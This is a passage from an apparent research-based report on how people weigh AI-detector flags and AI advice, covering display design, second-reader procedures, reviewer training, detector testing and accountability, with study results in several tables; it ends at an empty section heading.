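Readers can infer more from an AI label than the record contains. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labeling news headlines "AI-generated" made people believe the headlines less, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Participants assumed that an AI had produced the labeled content entirely, without supervision. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*, people gave five different interpretations of "AI-generated" and "with AI assistance".

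In the spring of 2024, Meta began putting the label "Made with AI" on pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, partly on the basis of data that editing programs write into files. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. Some had used an AI tool only to remove a speck or a small object. The program had correctly recorded this, but "Made with AI" implied that the picture was synthetic. In July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which was less misleading but also less informative. In September, it moved the label into a menu for pictures that people had only edited with AI. After that, a photograph with one speck removed and a photograph with an invented person added could both appear in the feed with no visible label.

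## Trials of interface and workflow design

Meta's new wording changed how people read its label without changing the underlying record. Designers can also vary when a reviewer sees a flag, how precise it is, what reasons accompany it and who makes the next decision. Researchers have tested most of these choices, though seldom on AI-made material. Their results for correct and incorrect advice need to be examined separately, because a design that helps people reject wrong advice can easily make them reject right advice too.

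### Judging before seeing the flag

If a teacher sees "98% AI" before reading an essay, the number may influence their judgement. One remedy is to hide the flag until the teacher has formed a view. Researchers call designs that make people think before they take advice "cognitive forcing". In a 2021 test by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people made nutrition choices with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to ask for it and some had to wait. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, but they disliked the most effective designs.

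Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that the 2021 results combine several designs, so it's hard to tell which worked. They tested two designs separately. Participants decided whether the two photographs in each pair showed the same person. A face-recognition program also gave an answer, which was right for 92.5% of pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

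In one experiment, 80 people saw the program's answer automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half, which they did for 27% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions. When the program was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask for its answer, because they often didn't ask. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better, but only 12 of the 160 answers were wrong, which is too few to be sure. Once people had asked, they followed the program more often than when its answer appeared automatically, and they were no better at rejecting its mistakes. People tend to ask when they are unsure, so showing a detector's answer only on request does little to help the reviewers who request it.

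In another experiment, 86 people judged each pair on their own and saw the program's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their answers. The table uses the paper's breakdown of decisions to compare this approach with showing the program's answer from the start.

| | First answer, before any advice | Advice from the start | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
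| Wrong when the program was right | 10.6% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong when the program was wrong | 25.6% | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Correct overall | 88.3% | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The two ways of giving advice did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Kokje and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The final decisions in this experiment showed the opposite, since people who judged first made fewer mistakes when the program was right and more when it was wrong.

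Kokje and colleagues attribute the extra mistakes to pairs where the person's first answer happened to match the program's error, so nothing prompted a second look. Judging first does better when those pairs are excluded, but that comparison is unfair because it removes the pairs people found hardest from only one design. A simpler explanation is that a message shown only when people disagree with the program influences them strongly. It led them to correct more of their own mistakes, but also to abandon 16% of the right answers that the program contradicted. Each person met only about three wrong answers per design, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

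There is less evidence on AI-made material. In a 2025 deepfake study, Cooper and colleagues found no effect of timing. Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's flag is still useful because it records their own view, which the measures of reliance described earlier require.

### Verdicts, percentages and levels

A flag can be a yes or no, a percentage, or one of a few levels. In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues proposed graded alarms, which use several levels to show how likely a problem is, as an alternative to yes-or-no alarms. The levels let a busy person save checking for uncertain cases. Wiczorek and Manzey tested the idea in 2014 with people who were also doing a second task. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, followed more of its alarms and did better on both tasks than with yes-or-no alarms.

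*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that showing people an AI's estimate as one of three levels, instead of an exact probability, did not measurably reduce their accuracy. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with or without estimates from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They were right 68.9% of the time without the estimates, 72.3% with exact probabilities and 72.5% with the three levels.

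The experiment had no yes-or-no condition, and it showed the levels as percentages (24%, 57% and 81%) instead of colours or words. The percentages were calibrated, so about 81% of the statements shown as 81% likely to be true were true. A detector's "81% AI" seldom means that about 81% of the texts with that score are AI-written, so a school that sorts raw scores into green, yellow and red would not be copying this design.

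More detail about a program's answer can make people surer of it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 75 people a face-matching program's answer, with or without a percentage for how similar the two faces were. The percentage raised accuracy by 1.1 points overall, and the whole gain came from cases where the program was right. When it was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage, though the difference could be chance. They also felt more certain of their decisions.

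Most of the program's wrong answers had similarity scores close to its cut-off, so a careful reader could have treated borderline scores with suspicion, but participants didn't manage to do this. Kokje and colleagues suggest that software might send borderline cases to a person instead of giving a firm answer. For a detector, that would mean a middle level labelled "uncertain" instead of a score that the reviewer has to interpret.

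In the study of timing, people who had to ask for the similarity score did so for 12% of the program's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. They seem to have asked when they already doubted the answer, and seeing the score didn't remove the doubt. They followed the program less often on the pairs where they asked for the score, which made their decisions worse when the program was right. When it was wrong, their average accuracy was higher, but not significantly.

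Stating the program's overall accuracy made little difference to performance. In the companion paper, 94 students read that the program was 95% accurate, read that it was 70% accurate, or read nothing about its accuracy. The program was about 93% accurate in all three conditions, and the students' performance did not differ significantly among them.

### Highlighted passages and written reasons

Many detectors highlight the sentences that contributed to a score, and a chatbot can write a paragraph defending any verdict. Either kind of explanation could help a reviewer notice that a flag is wrong, or just make the flag more persuasive.

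Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested both kinds of explanation on 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort rather than just saying "good job". GPT-4 gave a verdict on each item and was right on 16 of every 20. Depending on the display, people also saw a written reason, highlighting of the words that met the guidelines, or both. The table combines tutors and online workers. Its figures for when the AI was right are derived from the other two columns.

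| Display | Wrong when the AI was right | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | 53% | 71% |
| Verdict only | 17% | 71% | 72% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 15% | 72% | 73% |
| Verdict and written reason | 14% | 77% | 74% |
| All three | 12% | 78% | 75% |

Chen and colleagues found that written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI's verdict, whether or not it was right. The reasons significantly increased the number of wrong verdicts people followed, while highlighting made no significant difference. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, and people with the AI's help were still less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. People spent six or seven seconds on an item with only a verdict and between 10 and 13 seconds on one with an explanation, so they apparently read the reasons and were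 persuaded by them.

The trained tutors did no better than the online workers when working without AI. When shown the AI's verdicts, they followed the wrong ones less often but also overrode more of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was lower. Their training seems to have made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad.

Compared with a verdict alone, a written reason prevented about 3.4 mistakes per 100 right verdicts and caused about 6.6 per 100 wrong ones. If reasons had the same effects with AI-origin flags, a rough calculation suggests they would reduce total mistakes whenever more than about two-thirds of flags were right. But even with 91% of flags right, reasons that a teacher found helpful would do more harm than good if falsely accusing a student was more than about five times as bad as missing a case.

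Explanations might work better if they gave the reader something to check. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, built a text detector called TELL on this principle. It marks passages as signs of human or AI writing and gives a reason for each. In one example, it marked a passage describing a system with two servers, one of which was both the server and the client. A professor can confirm that this is a contradiction, but that doesn't establish who wrote the passage, since people contradict themselves too.

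TELL, a detector that explains its verdicts, caught 64% of AI texts at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. To test the explanations, Creo and Ranganath had five language models compare TELL's comments on 200 documents with comments by human experts. The models rated TELL's comments higher 72% of the time on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility. A convincing reason for a false flag could also score well. No people took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether the explanations would help a professor reject a wrong verdict.

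The training raises the same concern. TELL's reward for the wording of its reasons depended on how credible another language model rated them, not directly on whether the verdict was right. When Creo and Ranganath examined some of TELL's mistakes, they often couldn't find specific signs of human or AI writing. A detector that has to explain every verdict will give reasons in those cases too. Creo and Ranganath warn that explanations can anchor people to a wrong answer, and they designed TELL to mark evidence of both human and AI writing. That seems sensible, because a report that highlights only suspicious sentences gives the reviewer no counterevidence to weigh.

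According to Kokje and colleagues' paper on timing, Boyd and colleagues found in 2022 that an AI's yes-or-no verdict helped people identify synthetic faces, but a map highlighting the regions behind the verdict did not.

### A second reader when the first disagrees

All of these designs leave one person to decide how far to trust the software. The hybrid confirmation tree, the tiebreaking procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated, removes that decision:

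1. A person judges the item without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the item, also without seeing the AI's answer, and that person's judgement settles it.

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's answer and decides. They used more than 41,000 existing decisions from ten datasets, including one of deepfake videos. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

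The tree improved overall accuracy mainly by making better use of the AI's right answers. Compared with people who saw the AI's advice, it was correct about 10 percentage points more often when the AI was right and about 12 points less often when the AI was wrong. The net effect was positive because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the advice contradicted people's own answers, they accepted it only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. The tree therefore corrects underreliance, and would make overreliance worse.

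The tree found more of the real positives (such as actual cancers or deepfakes) in every dataset, but it was better at clearing the negatives in only half of them. A school has to consider this difference because, with AI-origin flags, the negatives are the innocent writers.

If everyone's errors are independent, and *h* is the accuracy of each reader and *a* that of the AI, the tree's accuracy is

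*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The tree is right when the first reader and the AI are both right, or when only one of them is right and the tiebreaker agrees with that one. With the earlier reader, who is right 69% of the time, and the detector, which is right 93% of the time, the tree would be right 87% of the time. A reader who saw the detector's verdict and responded to it as people in the ten datasets did would be right about 78% of the time. The detector alone would do better than either. The tree would also wrongly accuse about 13% of human writers, compared with the detector's 7%, because two mistaken readers can outvote a detector that correctly cleared an essay.

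A school could avoid that by using the tree only on flagged essays, so that nobody is accused without a flag. With the same figures, the school would wrongly accuse about 4% of human writers and catch 84% of AI essays. Nobody has tested this variant, and it would work less well if readers made the same errors as the detector.

An obvious drawback is that the tree required a second reader in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Compared with giving the first reader AI advice, pairing them with a strong second reader raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points, while pairing them with a weak one lowered it by 1 to 3. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving the most experienced people for the disputed cases.

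Explanations didn't generally close the gap. In 16 comparisons with explained AI advice, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results involved fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from genuine ones (51% accuracy). If teachers are equally poor at recognising current AI text, a second teacher's reading will add little more than noise. The tiebreakers in the simulation also didn't know they were settling a dispute, whereas a colleague who receives only disputed essays will know that either the detector or the first reader was suspicious.

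### Letting software decide the clear cases

Agarwal and colleagues ask which cases people should see. Their method uses a curve, V(*x*), which gives how often people are right when the AI shows them a probability of *x*. Someone who copied the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Cases should go to people only where the curve is above that figure, because that is where people improve on the AI's answers. Below it, they make the answers worse, and the software should decide alone.

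To estimate the curve, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They could search the web and learned the right answer after each statement. When the AI put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, much better than the AI, which did no better than chance. When the AI put it below 33% or above 69%, participants did worse than if they had copied the AI. The researchers then tried several arrangements on a new group of participants.

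| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Having the software decide the clear cases helped more than showing people its probability estimates. Once it had decided those cases, showing people its estimates for the others made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because "57% likely" is very little information to act on.

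People in this experiment put in less effort and still gave the AI too little weight. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. Across all statements, seeing the AI's probability reduced both searching and time spent by about a tenth. Automation bias predicts this drop in checking, but the drop only slightly reduced the quality of people's own evidence, mostly on statements that the AI rated as very likely false.

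Participants responded too weakly to the AI mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found themselves. When they said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the underuse of the AI's estimate would have added only 0.1. In their earlier study of radiologists, by contrast, the professionals discounted the AI but judged their own evidence about right. A message such as "this detector is very accurate" might therefore help experts who distrust software, but not amateurs who are overconfident in their own judgment.

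A more accurate AI leaves less for people to do. Using the same curve, Agarwal and colleagues predict the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model that classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. The best division of work would send 14% of the statements to people and raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Having people decide every case after seeing the model's probability would lower accuracy to 83%. Requiring a human to review every flag can therefore reduce accuracy, even when the reviewer sees everything the software has found.

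But accuracy gives false accusations and misses equal weight. Letting the software decide on essays could mean clearing low scores without review, which does little harm if few AI users score low. It could also mean penalising high scores without review, as NeurIPS did when it rejected papers that scored above 90%. The method can weight the two mistakes differently, and a school that considers false accusations much worse than misses would let the software clear essays but never penalise them.

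The method needs calibrated probabilities, which a school would have to estimate from essays of known authorship by similar students. A popular new humanizer could make those probabilities wrong within a term. The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. In the experiment, people working without the AI's estimates did about two points better than this assumption predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them.

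### A review screen for one flagged essay

The table sketches a screen that a teacher might use for a single essay. The evidence from AI-made material concerns faces and videos, not essays.

| What the screen does | Evidence from AI-origin tasks | Borrowed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the essay first and records the teacher's view | Timing made no difference with deepfakes | Mixed results in face matching |
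| Then shows the flag, even if the teacher agrees with it | None | People never reconsidered mistakes they shared with the face program |
| Gives one of three levels, with the share of flags at that level that are right | None | Three levels worked as well as exact percentages in fact-checking |
| Marks passages for and against AI, without a written argument | Maps of suspicious regions didn't help with synthetic faces | Written reasons made wrong verdicts more persuasive in the tutoring study |
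| Sends a disputed flag to a colleague, who sees only the essay | A simulation with deepfake videos | Simulations with nine other datasets |
| Offers "clear" and "ask for drafts", but no penalty | None | None; the reason is the cost of a false accusation |

Suppose the essay comes from the class where AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and the odds are 10 to 1 that AI wrote a flagged essay. Before seeing the flag, the teacher reads the essay and records that it is probably human, by about 2 to 1. Combining this judgment with the flag gives odds of 5 to 1 for AI. Because the teacher and the detector disagree, a colleague reads the essay and also favours a human author by 2 to 1. The odds fall to 2.5 to 1, or to somewhere between that and 5 to 1 if the two readers tend to make the same mistakes.

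The hybrid confirmation tree counts a weak reader's vote the same as a strong detector's, so it would now clear the student by two votes to one, even though AI is still more likely to have written the essay. The teacher asks for drafts instead and finds a full and plausible edit history. If honest students are ten times as likely to have one as students who used AI, as in the earlier example, the odds drop to 1 to 4, a 20% chance that AI wrote the essay, and the teacher clears the student. The drafts changed the odds by a factor of ten, while the two readers together changed them by a factor of four at most, so a school that can add only one extra step should ask for the drafts.

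## Trials of training and feedback

A school can also train reviewers to recognise AI-made text by eye, to know how often a particular detector errs, or to make a habit of checking flags. Success at one doesn't bring success at the others. A teacher might spot chatbot prose reliably without knowing a detector's false positive rate, or know the rate but never open a revision history.

### Learning to recognise AI text

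Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. In each pair, one passage was the original author's continuation of a text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants had to pick the human one. Those who saw the right answer after every pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who got their results only at the end. The feedback group also improved during the session. Its scores fluctuated, but the researchers estimated with a statistical model that its accuracy rose from roughly 55% on the earliest pairs to roughly 75% on the latest.

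Much of the gain seems to have come from dropping false rules. Participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that a person had written the more readable one. They also expected AI text to sound static and formal. A few people without feedback were wrong far more often than right, probably because they stuck to a rule that usually gave the wrong answer.

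Feedback also gave people a better sense of when they couldn't tell. Both groups were equally confident on average, but people without feedback made the most errors when they felt most certain, and did worse than chance at the top of the confidence scale. The feedback group did much better there. Even in that group, confidence did not significantly predict accuracy, so the clear benefit was that people were less often certain and wrong. That may matter more to a student than the extra right answers, because a teacher who feels unsure has a reason to ask for drafts.

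The skill itself adds little to a good detector. A score of 65.1% on pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 0.55, well below that of the earlier reader who improved a detector's accuracy by only one percentage point. Each pair contained exactly one AI passage, whereas a teacher reads one essay at a time and may have no AI text in the pile. The experiment therefore can't show whether training makes people more likely to accuse.

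Shorter training has helped less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, to only about 55%. According to Milička and colleagues, that training was a brief lesson before the task, and only the version with worked examples helped significantly.

### Readers who are already good at it

Some people can recognize AI-generated text without training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. One of the first five recruits, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then hired four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. These five experts read 300 articles, half of them by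 AI, in five rounds of 60. The rounds became harder, and in the last one the researchers told o1-Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, to avoid the clues the experts had said they looked for.

| Reader or detector | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | AI articles caught in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Expert 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 90% |
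| Expert 2 | 88% | 12% | 86.7% |
| Expert 3 | 59.3% | 2% | 0% |
| Expert 4 | 97.3% | 6% | 100% |
| Expert 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% |
| Pangram | 98% | 2% | 90% |
| Pangram, humanizer version | 99.3% | 2.7% | 96.7% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% | 46.7% |

The majority vote of five experts was wrong about one article in 300, slightly better than the best detector. A school with only one expert reader can't expect that accuracy. Individual experts wrongly flagged 5.6% of human articles on average, so if AI wrote 100 of a class's 1,000 essays, one such reader working alone would wrongly flag about 50 students. The vote removed these errors because the experts noticed different things. For example, one looked at the names of characters and another at how natural the quotations sounded.

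But one expert reader could still add a lot to a detector. The experts' average rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.7, nearly as high as the detector's 3 in the earlier examples. If an expert's errors were independent of the detector's, combining their judgments would raise the share of correct decisions from 93% to about 98%. The earlier conclusion that a reader adds almost nothing applies to ordinary readers.

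These results appear to conflict with the Czech experiment, in which frequent AI users did no better than people who rarely used it. Differences in how people used AI may explain this. Milička and colleagues asked only how often people used language models. Russell and colleagues' weaker readers included people who used them only for tasks other than writing, and that group performed at about chance. Regularly editing AI prose may teach people to recognize it in a way that other uses don't. The texts also differed in language and length, and five experts are too few to settle the matter.

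### Expertise and confidence

Professional experience with writing, a different kind of expertise, offers much less protection. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, so they mistook more than a third of the human texts for AI. Milička and colleagues summarise a 2024 study of student essays, by Fleckenstein and colleagues, in which novice and experienced teachers were both overconfident. The experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but could not classify weak ones, perhaps because they didn't expect AI to write badly.

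A school would learn very little about reviewers' accuracy by asking how confident they are. In Russell and colleagues' study, the four weaker readers wrongly flagged about half of the human-written articles as AI-generated, yet they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the five experts.

Expertise can protect writers from wrong flags, but the evidence supports this only for people who have shown the skill on texts of known origin. A teacher who is confident but untested may endorse a false flag or, like the trained tutors who overrode correct AI verdicts, dismiss a true one. Skill at recognising AI text also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will check a flag. The Greek teachers could all count correct answers, yet many only partly corrected a wrong mark.

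### Learning how often a detector errs

People can learn how to interpret a program's confidence scores if they find out each time whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people moving dots in two colours, along with an AI's answer about which colour was more numerous. Participants judged from the AI's stated confidence whether its answer was correct. There were equal numbers of each colour, so only the confidence score could help. When the AI was overconfident, participants' judgments were right 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten, in an exercise that took about nine minutes.

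Participants found the pattern much harder to learn when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that condition, 44% never really learned it, compared with under 15% in the others. Detector scores could be hard to learn from in a similar way. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, and its scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A good detector is rarely wrong, and its false alarms may have scores at the very top of the scale, as the Granta story did on two detectors if the Commonwealth reviewers were right.

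People who never see the correct answers can miss even extreme differences in an AI's accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed hard reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. When they didn't, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one. One-line hints gave similar results to conversations in this respect, which makes it more plausible that the finding applies to flags.

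Calibration means matching trust to how often a signal is right, and a person who never learns which signals were right has nothing to match trust to. They can fall back on whether the detector agrees with them, but that works only if their own judgement is good. Suppose a lecturer is right about 60% of essays. A detector that is right 93% of the time, with errors independent of the lecturer's, will agree with the lecturer on about 59% of essays, while a coin toss will agree on 50%. The lecturer would have to keep a careful tally of more than 100 essays to tell the detector from the coin.

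Teachers and editors seldom learn who wrote a text, and even when they get feedback, it doesn't always work. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes cases where corrective feedback leaves a person's belief unchanged, changes it too little, or changes the belief but not the person's reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer's students kept following a poor aid even though they were told the right answer every time, so reviewers may need an explicit instruction to stop using a bad detector.

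### Practising with an aid that fails

The best evidence on the habit of checking comes from experiments with a simulated spacecraft. Participants manage its air supply while an automated aid announces faults, diagnoses them and recommends repairs. They can verify a diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used the simulation to compare warning people that the aid might fail with letting them practise while it sometimes failed. Of the 24 participants, those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly.

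Practice did not eliminate the errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in that test. That is about five people, so the experiment is better evidence that practice increases checking than that it prevents commission errors.

A larger experiment gives stronger evidence for the second point. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey warned all 88 participants that the aid was imperfect and told them always to check it. Among those who had never seen it fail, 20.4% followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start. Five of the 11 people who made the error had looked at all the information they needed to avoid it, but four of those five seem not to have taken it in.

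The benefit is specific to the kind of failure practised. In a companion study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had some participants practise with an aid that failed to announce two of ten faults. Later, 18% of them overlooked the first fault the aid failed to announce, compared with 80% of those who had only heard a warning. But when the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, about 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By the second unannounced fault, the groups were nearly level at 18% and 22%, so the warned group had apparently learned the same lesson from a single failure during the test.

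In a separate experiment, 45 people returned a week after training. Those who had practised with missed faults were again very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, and the differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test. This suggests that training for AI-origin flags should include both human essays that are wrongly flagged and AI essays that are not flagged, and that the effects of one session may not last a school year. Checking was also unusually easy in the simulation, because participants had hours of practice at finding faults by hand and needed only a few clicks. A teacher would have to learn how to read a revision history before practising the habit of opening one.

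### Testing a detector on known items

A school or magazine can create the missing feedback with a seeded test set of human and AI items of known origin from its own setting. The human items might be essays from before ChatGPT or, better, essays typed under supervision this term. The AI items should come from current models, using prompts that students are likely to use, and should include polished and humanized versions. Staff run every item through the detector, judge some themselves, and then learn the correct answers.

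A clean result is stronger evidence when the test includes more human items. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human essays has a 0.99ⁿ probability of clearing *n* independent ones. For 50 essays that is 61%, so a perfect score on 50 is little evidence against a 1% rate. The probability falls to 5% at 299 essays. The table gives the corresponding numbers for other rates.

| False positive rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Human items needed, with no false flags |
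|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one false flag turns up, the school needs about 470 human-written essays to reach the same conclusion about a 1% rate. The essays should come from different people, since ten essays from each of 30 students are not 300 independent tests. Few teachers could assemble 300 suitable essays alone, but a department or district could. Even a rate just under 1% would leave about a third of flags wrong in the earlier class where AI wrote 20 of 1,000 essays.

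Measuring a detector's accuracy and practising with its errors require different selections of essays from the set. A good detector might produce two false flags in 300 essays, too few to practise on, so a trainer would have to add false flags to human work and remove true ones from AI work. Teachers who practise on that selection could conclude that the detector is wrong half the time and become more inclined to ignore it. The trainer should tell them afterwards how often the detector was wrong on the full set.

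Training sessions should probably be short. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) asked people to judge news texts and found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items. After about 30, accuracy declined and participants increasingly answered "fake", which is a bad habit for reviewers to develop before they mark students' work.

### How quickly the lessons age

Expert 3 in Russell and colleagues' study caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds. When the researchers switched to o1-Pro, Expert 3's detection rate fell to 17%, and then to zero. Expert 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and the new model used both. Nobody told the experts which articles they had got wrong, so Expert 3 had no reason to change the rule. In the last round, Expert 1 wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles, compared with at most 7% in any earlier round.

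Knowledge about tools also goes out of date, which can make people too sceptical of them. A reviewer who learned in 2024 that chatbots can't recognise AI writing was right at the time. In a test reported by *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), GPT-4o correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written the prose for 55% of documents. GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2, a current model from Anthropic, reached 94%.

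In the same work, false positives rose on newer text, though AI may have written some of those articles. That uncertainty is a good reason to test on supervised writing rather than an old archive, which might make a detector look safer than it is on today's students. A school can reuse its human-written items for several years, but it should generate new AI items and repeat the test whenever the detector is updated or students start using a new model.

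## Accountability, procedure and law

A teacher who has practised on essays of known origin may still stop checking flags in a busy week, especially if nobody asks about the results. An obvious remedy is to make reviewers accountable, so that they expect to have to justify their decisions to somebody. Experiments suggest that this can work, but only if people are held accountable for the right thing.

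### What reviewers answer for

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran another study with their flight simulator and its imperfect automated aid. They told some students in advance that they would have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed or their steering. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those accountable only for speed or steering did not. A university that holds its integrity staff accountable for how quickly they close cases is using a kind of accountability that did not reduce errors in this study.

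The evidence from professionals is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. Professionals may also already feel so responsible that an experimenter's demand adds little, which could be true of teachers too.

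*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. If accountable students were resisting the worse aid's bad advice, reviewers with a poor detector would gain the most from accountability. The gap could also have closed because accountable students made too little use of the better aid.

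In a 1999 review of this research, the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock distinguished accountability for outcomes from accountability for process. A teacher accountable for outcomes has to show that the accusation was right, while one accountable for process has to justify how they reached it, for example by showing that they asked for drafts and considered the student's explanation.

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to know they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and the audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and process, and have views that the decision-maker doesn't know. People who know what the audience thinks tend to agree with it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they did. So a teacher who first hears about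 a review after sending an accusation is likely to collect arguments for the accusation, and one who knows that the integrity office trusts Turnitin has a reason to trust it too.

Holding people accountable for their process does not always work better than holding them accountable for outcomes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a ten-month forecasting tournament in which people accountable for outcomes predicted world events more accurately than people accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But the forecasters eventually found out what had happened. A school that seldom learns who wrote an essay can't hold reviewers accountable for judging it correctly, so it can usually review only the process they followed.

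The risk is that reviewers learn to make the file look complete. For example, a lecturer who must list supporting evidence can satisfy the form by writing "repetitive style". Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, warn that the experiments favouring process accountability have blind spots.

### A second reviewer and an order to check

Schools often pass a flagged case to a second person, but this can achieve little. In Skitka's study, pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. The average crew followed 54% of the aid's wrong instructions. If two people with that error rate had checked independently, and either could have stopped the error, both would have followed only about 29% of the wrong instructions.

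The partners had different jobs. One steered and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch the gauges and had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Skitka also discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. In an earlier experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes as people working alone. A companion study of professional pilots tested only two-person crews, so it could show that pairs still made these errors but not whether a lone pilot would have made more.

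These results are a warning about shared responsibility, and apply less to a second reader who works separately. In the hybrid confirmation tree, the second person judges without seeing the first person's answer or the AI's. A panel whose file contains a score of 98% and a colleague's accusation can't judge that independently.

Skitka's experiment also tested different instructions. All the students knew that the aid could be wrong.

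| What students heard beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's messages | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's messages | 3.31 |
| They must check, and how people come to over-rely on such aids | 2.59 |

Ordering people to check did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Explaining omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, but had no effect on omission errors. A staff handbook that says "do not rely on the score alone" is more like the order than the explanation, so a school has little reason to expect that sentence by itself to reduce errors much.

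### Who gets the blame

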